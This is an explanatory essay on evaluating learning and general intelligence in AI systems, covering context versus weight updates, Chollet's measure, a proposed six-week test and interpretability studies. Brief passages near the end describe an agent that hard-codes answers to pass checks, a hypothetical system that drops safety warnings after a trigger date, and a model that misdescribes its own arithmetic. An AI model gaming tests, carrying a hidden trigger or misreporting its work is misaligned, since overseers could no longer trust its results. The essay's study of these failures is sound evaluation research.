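Schuurmans used only 29 different prompts, so he could check that the model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM, answered each one correctly. The prompts took effort to write, and some other models failed. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later showed that a model needs no external memory to be universal if it can keep generating text without limit.

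The proof does not cover speed. Each step of the Turing machine takes one call to the model. At one call a second, a million steps would take more than eleven days, whereas an ordinary processor would need a fraction of a second. The proof also assumes unlimited memory, which no real system has.

The result also shows little about learning. Schuurmans wrote the prompts, so the model didn't have to work out what to record or how to use it. A table with 29 rows could replace the model, and the system would still be computationally universal. The result refutes the claim that fixed weights make some computations impossible, but it doesn't answer Patel's objection that systems with notes improve too slowly at real work.

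### Learning from context compared with learning from training

A fact in a model's notes can be better integrated with the rest of its knowledge than a fact in its weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, found this for simple fine-tuning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new information either in its context or through fine-tuning, then tested it on conclusions that followed from that information.

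One data set described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". After fine-tuning on sentences that gave the name first, the model had to choose the name that matched a description. It was almost never right, because it tended to choose names that had appeared as answers in training. When the model had the whole data set in its context instead, it was almost always right. An assistant trained on the sentence "Miriam is the new accountant" might likewise fail to answer "Who is the new accountant?"

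Lampinen and colleagues also invented a world of 110 categories with nonsense names, so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. For example, if "gruds" are "abmes" and all "abmes" are "rony", then "gruds" are "rony". In-context learning again did better than fine-tuning at reversing statements and combining them, though by a smaller margin. Both methods did poorly when the training data gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest. After fine-tuning, the model could sometimes reverse statements in this world, perhaps because it could also work out the answer from related facts.

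Fine-tuning improved greatly when the researchers first had a model work out consequences of the data in context, then added these to the training material. In many cases it then did better than in-context learning. The weakness therefore lay in the training method, not in storing knowledge in weights. The study used one model from 2024 and mostly artificial facts, so the size of the gap may differ for newer systems. However, other researchers have found the failure to reverse statements in several models.

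Tests of agents on longer series of tasks also favour context. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave agents related tasks in six fields, including programming, disease forecasting and database searches. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names. An agent that learns the names needs fewer queries as it goes on. Halfway through, the database changes, so the agent must also discard what is out of date.

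To separate learning from existing ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its accumulated experience and calculated:

Normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have gained 15 of the 60 points it had been missing, or 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context had the highest gain, at 25.4%. The same model with a notepad that it updated itself gained 18.2%. ACE, which keeps a "playbook" of lessons, gained only 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 for a full run. Agents often stuck to early beliefs even when feedback showed that those beliefs were wrong.

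These results support Patel's doubts about summaries, since the model did better with the full record than with its own notes. They don't show that weight updates would work better, because none of the systems tested changed its weights.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) directly compared changing weights with keeping notes in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four settings: a software repository, a set of apps used mainly for file tasks, a simulated laboratory and a database. The agent made 16 attempts at each task before learning anything from it, and only those attempts counted. It could then keep records of its attempts in the context, train an adapter on them, or do both.

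With no learning, the agent succeeded in 28.8% of attempts. Keeping past attempts in context raised this to 49.4%, a bigger gain than any form of training produced on its own. Combining context with reinforcement learning gave the best result, 51.6%. The last two figures are the best of several variants, so the 2.2-point difference is not strong evidence by itself. But reinforcement learning also raised the average under all four methods of managing the context. A second training method, in which the model learned from a version of itself that had been given the feedback, had mixed effects.

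Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that agents with records of past attempts in context looked up less about their surroundings, but often failed to inspect the new task or check their work. Reinforcement learning restored some of the checking without the extra lookups. This suggests that an agent can learn different things from context and from changes to its weights. Here, the agent learned how the database worked from the records, and training improved how it used them.

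Learning from context does not always work better than updating weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite a study by Fallah and colleagues in which models followed instructions better under adversarial conditions when they learned through weight updates. Each series in Mirtaheri and colleagues' own experiment had only 21 to 44 tasks, which an employee may do in a week, so the experiment doesn't show which method would work better after a year.

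### Measuring how fast a system learns

A tester could ignore where a system stores what it learns and record only how quickly its performance improves. In the earlier notation, a system that both trains and keeps notes has a state made up of its weights θₜ and its stored data sₜ, and past experience can affect its answers through either. Two systems that respond in the same way to every possible history have identical learning curves, even if one has changed only θ and the other only s.

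François Chollet, who created the first ARC puzzles, proposed a measure of this kind in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill at any task with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes:

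value of the skill × GD / (P + E)

- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already has before it starts.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information it receives while learning, measured against the length of the solution.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that neither the system's starting knowledge nor the simplest program that fits the training examples supplies.

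Chollet divides a task's generalisation difficulty (GD) by the sum of the system's prior knowledge (P) and experience, then averages this ratio over a range of tasks and possible courses of training. Suppose two systems start with P = 0.2 and learn a task with GD = 0.4. If the first needs experience of 0.3, its ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the second absorbs less from each example and needs 0.6, its ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A system that started with more of the answer would also score lower, even if it ended up equally skilled.

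Chollet's formula has no term for where a system stores what it learns. He describes a learner as having an internal state that it updates after feedback, and this state could consist of weights, notes or both. But the measure can't be calculated from behaviour alone, because P, the term for prior knowledge, depends on what was in the system at the start. An encyclopedia would count as prior knowledge whether it was in the notes file or the weights.

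Like Legg and Hutter's score, all three quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Chollet recommends tasks that assume only what people know from birth, such as basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes. ARC-AGI-3's wordless games continue this approach.

Chollet did not claim that his definition of intelligence was the only correct one. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. The example of a retired judge who learns slowly but still reasons well about hard cases supports this doubt.

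In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, also put learning first, but they want to drop the term AGI. They argue that humans are specialists whose limits are hard for us to see. For example, even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is poor at chess compared with a computer. They propose instead building AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure a system by how quickly it learns new tasks.

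Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Chollet about adaptability but reject his use of human intelligence as the benchmark. They expect progress to come from models that learn to predict how the world changes, rather than from models that predict the next token. But their definition requires no particular architecture, so a language model with a notes file would qualify if it adapted fast enough.

Speed is easier to measure than Chollet's ratio, but testers still have to control for prior knowledge, because a system that already knows a task needs no time to learn it. The definition also leaves open whether to count hours, examples or computing power, which matters because a system could learn in an hour by practising a million times in simulation. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet defined which tasks are useful.

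### A six-week test

A test of learning on the job could use the customs rules of three invented countries, which no model could know from training. The system would classify shipments and learn the rules from feedback on individual cases. Its makers would fix its configuration beforehand. During the test it could use its own notes, adapters or weight updates, but it would get no human help. People with notebooks would do the same work for comparison.

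- In week 1 the system learns the first country's rules and takes a test without feedback.
- In weeks 2 and 3 one copy of the system learns the second country's rules, some of which conflict with the first's. Another copy does unrelated office work.
- In week 4 both copies take another test on the first country. That country then changes five rules without notice, and only the feedback on later cases reveals it.
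- In week 5 the copy that has learned both countries learns a third, whose rules follow the same underlying logic. A fresh copy learns the third country alone.
- In week 6 the experienced copy faces questions about everything, including reversed questions and details that came up only once.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Retention | For the copy that did office work: (week 4 score − score before training) / (week 1 score − score before training) |
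| Transfer | Cases the fresh copy needs to master the third country / cases the experienced copy needs |
| Interference | Week 4 score of the copy that did office work − week 4 score of the copy that learned the second country |
| Cost | Money, computing and time per correct answer, week by week |

If the score on the first country rose from 25 to 85 in week 1 and was 70 in week 4, the system would have kept 45 of the 60 points it gained, so retention would be 0.75. If the fresh copy needed 200 cases to master the third country and the experienced copy needed 50, transfer would be 200/50, or 4. Interference is easier to measure in the system than in people because testers can copy the system, whereas with people they would have to compare separate groups.

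Any measure of how much computation a system uses has to include work done between sessions, or a system that trained all night would appear to use no more than one that did nothing. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) counts searches, summary rewrites and adapter updates when it compares memory methods.

The test also needs enough material that a system couldn't pass by keeping everything in context. Eight hours of continuous speech comes to about 128,000 tokens, so thirty such days would produce 3.8 million, nearly four times a million-token window. The testers should repeat the test in several orders and invent new countries each time, since a later model might have trained on the old ones.

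### Which mechanisms would the test reveal?

The different ways of learning would probably leave different patterns in the results, though their makers could hide many of them.

| Mechanism | Likely pattern | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Full record in context | The cost of each answer rises every week, then the oldest material disappears | Caching and a larger window |
| Compacted notes | Steady cost; general rules survive but rare details and reasons go missing | Keeping the full record for searches |
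| Retrieval | Exact details survive, but the system misses rules that the question does not hint at | A better search |
| Weight updates | Cheap answers but expensive training; reversed questions and old skills suffer | Adding reversed statements and old examples to the training |

These patterns are predictions from the experiments and calculations above, and they can't identify a mechanism with certainty. A system that failed the reversed questions might simply have taken poor notes. The pattern in resource use is also visible only to someone who can see what the system consumes, so a customer who pays a flat monthly fee would not notice it.

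A tester who looked only at results would miss some differences between systems. One system might train an adapter every night while another rewrote its notes, and both might retain, transfer and adapt equally well with the same resources. The tester could not conclude from their scores that only the first had learned. Their performance might still diverge in the twentieth week, if the notes outgrew their space or the repeated training began to damage old skills. Only a test that ran that long could detect the change.

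## What can a look inside show that test scores cannot?

Every test has to end, and the tester then has to judge how the system will do on tasks the test left out. Statistics can help with part of that judgement. Suppose a system passes 300 tasks in a row, each drawn independently from the same large pool. If its true failure rate were p, its chance of passing them all would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. In general, n passes without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence level.

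Even a 1% failure rate can be a serious problem. An assistant that fails on 1% of steps has only a 37% chance of finishing a hundred-step job without a mistake, if the failures are independent. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million, a tester would need about three million passes without a failure.

The limit also applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as those in the test. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) on records of chess games and checked whether they made illegal moves. One model was trained on 10 million games of random legal moves. It made an illegal move in 17% of games against an opponent that played the moves the model rated most likely, in 67% against one that played random legal moves, and in 97% against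 one that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply.

The model was the same in all three tests. A tester who ran thousands of games against the first opponent would have measured the 17% rate very precisely but had no warning of the 97% rate. Strange positions are not always harder, either. A model trained on 16 million human games made illegal moves in 11% of games against random play, but in 29% of games against an opponent that played the model's own top-ranked moves.

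### From a mechanism to new tasks

Knowing how a system works could support a claim about tasks outside the pool. For example, engineers know that a pocket calculator's circuit adds digit by digit and carries, and that this method is correct for all numbers that fit the display. They can therefore show that the calculator isn't broken with a few trials, without trying every sum.

This reasoning depends on three assumptions. The engineers must have described the mechanism correctly, without missing a part that sometimes interferes. The method must work for the whole class of tasks, which the engineers can prove for the calculator. And the device must use that method on the new task instead of switching to another one. This last assumption is especially hard to establish for a language model, which may handle the same request differently when the wording or its notes change.

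Knowing how a system works can also weaken the claim that it is generally intelligent. If it passed the 300 tasks by looking up stored answers, like a small version of Block's machine, those passes would be little evidence of how it would do on a 301st.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined whether four openly available language models answer short sums such as "226 − 68 =" by using a general method, like the column subtraction children learn, or by recalling memorised answers.

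To find the parts of a model that mattered, the researchers ran it on one sum, then ran it again with one part's activity replaced by that part's activity from a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer shifted towards that of the other sum, the part was important. These important parts made up a circuit. When the researchers kept the circuit working and replaced all other activity with average values, Llama3-8B, their main example, kept 96% of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer.

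Inside the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that each responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. Each neuron slightly raised the score of the answers that fitted its pattern, and 158 scored highest because many neurons raised its score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and they could assign 91% of the most important neurons to such rules. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other sums fell less.

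This study is internal because the researchers changed the mechanism and observed the effect. It also affects how we should interpret a score. Someone who gets 95% on three-digit sums by working in columns can probably do six-digit sums too, with a few more slips. The same score gives no such reason for confidence if it comes from a collection of rules about particular ranges of numbers.

The result does not apply to every way a language model can do arithmetic. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier and had to answer immediately, whereas a model that writes out its working or runs a program uses a different process. Llama3-8B also represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues say that models that process digits separately might work differently. The researchers chose the categories of rules themselves, so they may have missed patterns that make no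 sense to people.

### A general method in a small network

Researchers have also found a network using a method that works for every question in its domain. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied small transformers trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their study, describes the network as a one-layer transformer and the task as addition on a clock with 113 numbers, where 100 + 20 = 7.

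The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, and combines them using a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. With k = 30, the same wrong answer scores about −0.10. The network adds the scores for several values of k, so the right answer's total is clearly the highest.

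Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the calculation and observing the effect. They also followed the network through training and found that it first memorised the training examples, then gradually built the general method, and finally removed the memorised answers. Scores on new sums rose sharply only in the last phase, because until then the memorised answers had interfered with the method. Halfway through training, a tester who saw only the scores would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

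Looking inside can therefore raise an estimate of ability as well as lower it. For the finished network, however, it adds little assurance, because a tester could ask all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The network's method is also general only for addition on a clock with 113 numbers. It doesn't enable the network to multiply, or to add on a clock with 114 numbers.

Networks with the same perfect score can have different mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which a change to the training settings produced a different circuit, and proposes a single abstract description that fits all the circuits. Whether two networks use "the same method" may depend on how detailed the description is. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains mathematically how training produces such mechanisms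 from random starting weights. Such a complete explanation is possible partly because the networks are tiny and researchers already understood the mathematics of modular addition.

### Good directions from a bad map

Several well-known studies of what models have learned about the world rely on behaviour instead. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for journeys through Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the training data gave only the start, destination and list of turns for each journey. They trained different models on shortest routes, shortest routes with random variations, and random walks. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys.

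The usual test checks whether each move the model suggests is legal. Vafa and colleagues show how weak this test is with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

They therefore tested longer sequences. A "compression" score measures how well the model's output matches the rule that two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, must allow the same continuations. When routes end in different places, the allowed continuations must differ, and a "distinction" score measures how many of these differences the model reproduces. A perfect map would score 1 on both.

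| Training routes | Suggested turn is legal | Location readable from the model's internal state | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with variations | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Low scores coincided with practical failures. When the researchers gave each turn a 1% chance of a random detour, the shortest-route model's share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%. The model trained on random walks still completed 74% of its journeys when three in four turns were detours.

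The location reading is the only internal measure in the table, and it gave a misleadingly good impression. The researchers obtained it with a probe, a simple program trained to work out the current intersection from the model's internal activity. A probe can succeed whenever the information is present, even if the model doesn't use it. Balogh and Jelasity found the same problem in chess. They built an opponent that chose moves to make the board position harder to read from the model's internal state. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, this opponent provoked illegal moves in 54% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that played at random. They concluded that in most of their models the readable board had no causal role in choosing the next move.

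*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) combined both kinds of evidence. It tested a taxi model by keeping two starting routes the same and moving the destination further away. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the internal state after both routes still gave the correct shared intersection in 99.8% of cases. Illegal moves became more common as the score fell. The model apparently represented the two routes as meeting at the same intersection, but then failed to track its position on the longer drive ahead. A low compression score therefore need not mean that a model treats one place as two, and an engineer would need a different remedy for a tracking failure.

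Behavioural tests of larger models have given mixed results. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), GPT-5 with reasoning explored all of a medium-sized map and reached every goal, while many open models did much worse. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models did not fully solve a task that required using a new spatial layout described in the context, though many of them did much better than open models. Both studies used models from 2025, so they do not show what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do.

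### Kepler or Newton?

A year later, Vafa and a partly different team asked whether a model that predicts planets' orbits has learned anything like Newton's law of gravity (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*). Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from their elliptical shape, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also accounts for falling objects and tides. The team trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means the predictions fit the data perfectly).

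They then trained the same model a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. A model that had learned Newton's law should have needed only a few examples to apply it. But the formula they found made no physical sense and changed completely from one sample of solar systems to the next. When they used a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, they found the correct law every time.

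This too is a behavioural test, since it measures what a model does after a little new training. Vafa and colleagues chose it deliberately, arguing that the inner workings of large models are hard to understand and that even a correct description of them may not show how a model will behave on new data.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the inside of the same model and found a likely cause. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model started training with no information about which positions were close together. After training, a probe could recover the positions only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate distances, the model could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

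Liu and colleagues then trained their own models on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could see. They could read Newton's forces almost perfectly from the internal activity of a model that saw only two positions (R² of about 0.999). In a model that saw 100, they could read the forces less accurately (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998). This "Keplerian" model also made better predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to small errors.

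On familiar orbits, the model with the deeper physics inside it scored lower. Liu and colleagues speculate that it would do better in unfamiliar situations. A tester could check by giving a planet a sudden push halfway round its orbit. The Newtonian model should predict the planet's path from its new speed and direction, while the other would still be fitting an ellipse to positions from before the push.

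### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who is tired may produce a broken sentence but still know the grammar. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI and argued that a difference in scores shows a difference in ability only if the test puts people and machines under comparable limits.

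One of his examples concerns images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that an image classifier confidently labels as objects, such as a penguin. The classifier had to choose a label from a fixed list, while people could say that they saw nonsense, so their different answers may not mean that they see the images differently. When experimenters asked people to guess which label the classifier had chosen, people did better than chance. The ARC-AGI-3 results raise the same concern, because human players kept their private thoughts between moves and a model under the Standard harness did not.

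The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways human-centred assumptions can lead testers to underestimate language models. Testers may overlook something incidental that stops a model from showing an ability, such as confusing instructions or too little room to write out its reasoning. One example is the half-trained network that could already add on a clock, but whose memorised answers interfered. Testers may also dismiss a model's success because its method is not the human one, a mistake Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism.

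A tester can heed their warning without accepting every mechanism. It is fairer to judge a method by the range of questions it can answer than by whether a person would use it. People do not add clock times with trigonometry, but the small network's method gives the right answer to every question in its domain, so rejecting it for being strange would be a mistake. The bag of heuristics deserves more suspicion, though only because its rules are narrow and may fail on larger numbers. People also use narrow rules, such as rejecting the answer to a multiplication because its last digit is wrong.

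The distinction can also be used to excuse any failed system, because a defender could say that the ability was there but something blocked it. That claim becomes testable if the defender names the obstacle and predicts that removing it will raise the score. Astra's score, for example, rose when the harness retained its reasoning.

### Predictions from architecture

Some critics argue that the design of language models limits what they can ever do. Such an argument is stronger the more precisely it shows how the design leads to the limit. In 1998 Gary Marcus reported that a simple type of network, trained to copy binary numbers ending in 0, failed to copy numbers ending in 1. It failed because training never changed the weights attached to an input that was always zero, a cause similar to that of the forgetting in the two-weight model described earlier. The limit followed from the mathematics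 of that type of network.

Transformers use the same weights at every position in a text, so the proof does not apply to them directly. But a related problem can occur when a model has separate tokens for similar things, as the orbit model did with its 7,000 bins per coordinate.

Marcus's later predictions are broader. In 2022 he argued that scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) would not solve the field's core problems. He also predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming. According to R&D World, its 2025 launch met considerable backlash from some people. The prediction was right about that reception, but whether a model is underwhelming depends on what people had hoped for. On the test battery that Marcus co-authored, GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.

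GPT-6 Astra scored about eight times as high as its predecessor on unfamiliar games under the same harness, which counts against the general claim that progress has stalled. It does not refute the narrower claim about scaling alone, because companies have also changed how they train models to reason. That claim remains largely untested, since a fair test would increase only size, data and computing power. Marcus proposes systems that combine several kinds of mechanism, and current practice may be closer to this than the word "scaling" suggests, because models now routinely run code.

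In January 2022, Yann LeCun predicted on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, however powerful the model became, because no text explains this. Within about a year, language models were answering the question correctly. LeCun had underestimated what text contains, or what a model can infer from it. He could still reply that answering in words is different from predicting how real objects move. Correct answers about tables do not settle whether he is right about that, but testing a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen could help.

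LeCun has also argued that errors must build up in any model that produces one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of going wrong and no error can be repaired, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1% and the answer is 10,000 tokens long, this probability is about 1 in 22,000. The arithmetic is sound, but a model can notice a mistake and correct it in later text. Models that write long chains of reasoning often do better than those that answer at once, contrary to what the formula would suggest.

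Errors do build up in some systems. When Liu and colleagues first trained a transformer on continuous coordinates, small errors grew until the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. They kept step-by-step prediction but greatly reduced the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to recover from slightly wrong inputs. The limit here came from the combination of a design and a training method, and critics who look only at the design may think it is permanent.

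Claims that leave out the connecting steps deserve less weight. In Brodsky's *How smart is machine intelligence?*, an IBM article about the taxi study, the IBM executive Brent Smolinski says that a large language model "can't do deductive reasoning" because "it's not set up to do that". The article describes the taxi models as large language models, but they had learned only from lists of directions. Vafa and colleagues tested language models separately, on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, yet scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often judged the same situation differently when the clues were worded differently. This is evidence of inconsistency, but it does not show that the design makes deduction impossible.

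### The case for better behavioural tests

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that researchers should study AI agents as other scientists study people and animals, by watching what they do and changing their surroundings. They agree that a single score can hide important differences. In one example, two agents each repair a program, and both repaired versions pass every check. One agent has written special answers for the cases in the checks, while the other has fixed the underlying fault. Researchers can tell the two apart by reading the record of edits or by testing the programs on new cases, without examining the agents' weights.

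They state formally that if two agents get the same score but differ in some property, such as robustness, the score does not identify that property. A good behavioural test adds a second measurement that tells the agents apart. They cite a study of walking robots in which a simple controller that repeated a fixed rhythm and ignored its sensors was competitive on standard benchmarks with controllers trained by trial and error. When the researchers added noise to the sensor readings, the trained controllers performed much worse, while the simple one kept working. Someone judging the controllers by how sophisticated their designs were would probably have expected the reverse.

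Cherep and colleagues regard internal studies as a useful complement, but they doubt that findings about circuits easily translate into claims about how an agent behaves across settings. The doubt is reasonable for agents whose behaviour also depends on a harness, tools and stored notes, because someone who fully understood the weights could still not know that the harness drops old messages.

Behavioural tests can miss problems because testers can only vary the conditions they think of. Suppose a system worked normally until a certain date and then began to leave out safety warnings. Tests before that date would not find the problem unless someone happened to set the system's clock forward. Inspecting the system might reveal a part that responds to dates, and testers would then know to vary the date. They would still have to run that test to find out what the part does.

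### How far can researchers see into frontier models?

Outsiders can't apply most of these methods to closed models. A researcher needs a model's weights to switch off a neuron or replace its activity, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models. Nikankin and colleagues could do their study only because all four of their models were openly available. An outside tester of a closed model usually sees its answers, sometimes the probabilities it gives to different words, and perhaps a summary of its reasoning.

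Companies can examine their own models, but even with full access the work is slow and incomplete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered short prompts. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the approximate size of the answer and another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic reported that its method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

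The model's false account of its own addition shows why testers shouldn't treat a written explanation as a look inside. A chain of reasoning may influence the answer, and reading it can help a tester, but it is still output. Models that reason at length are also harder to study, because their calculations run through thousands of tokens. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* describes these models' internal mechanisms as even more opaque than those of ordinary language models.

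Evidence of general intelligence would be much harder to find inside a network than evidence of how it adds. Researchers who studied addition knew the right answers and several possible methods, so they could recognise the method a model used. But researchers have no agreed description of what general intelligence would look like inside a network. A promising sign would be a mechanism that supports many unrelated abilities, all of which get worse when it is disabled. Disabling a part that only helps the model read its instructions would have the same effect, though, so researchers would also have to show that the mechanism itself solves new problems.
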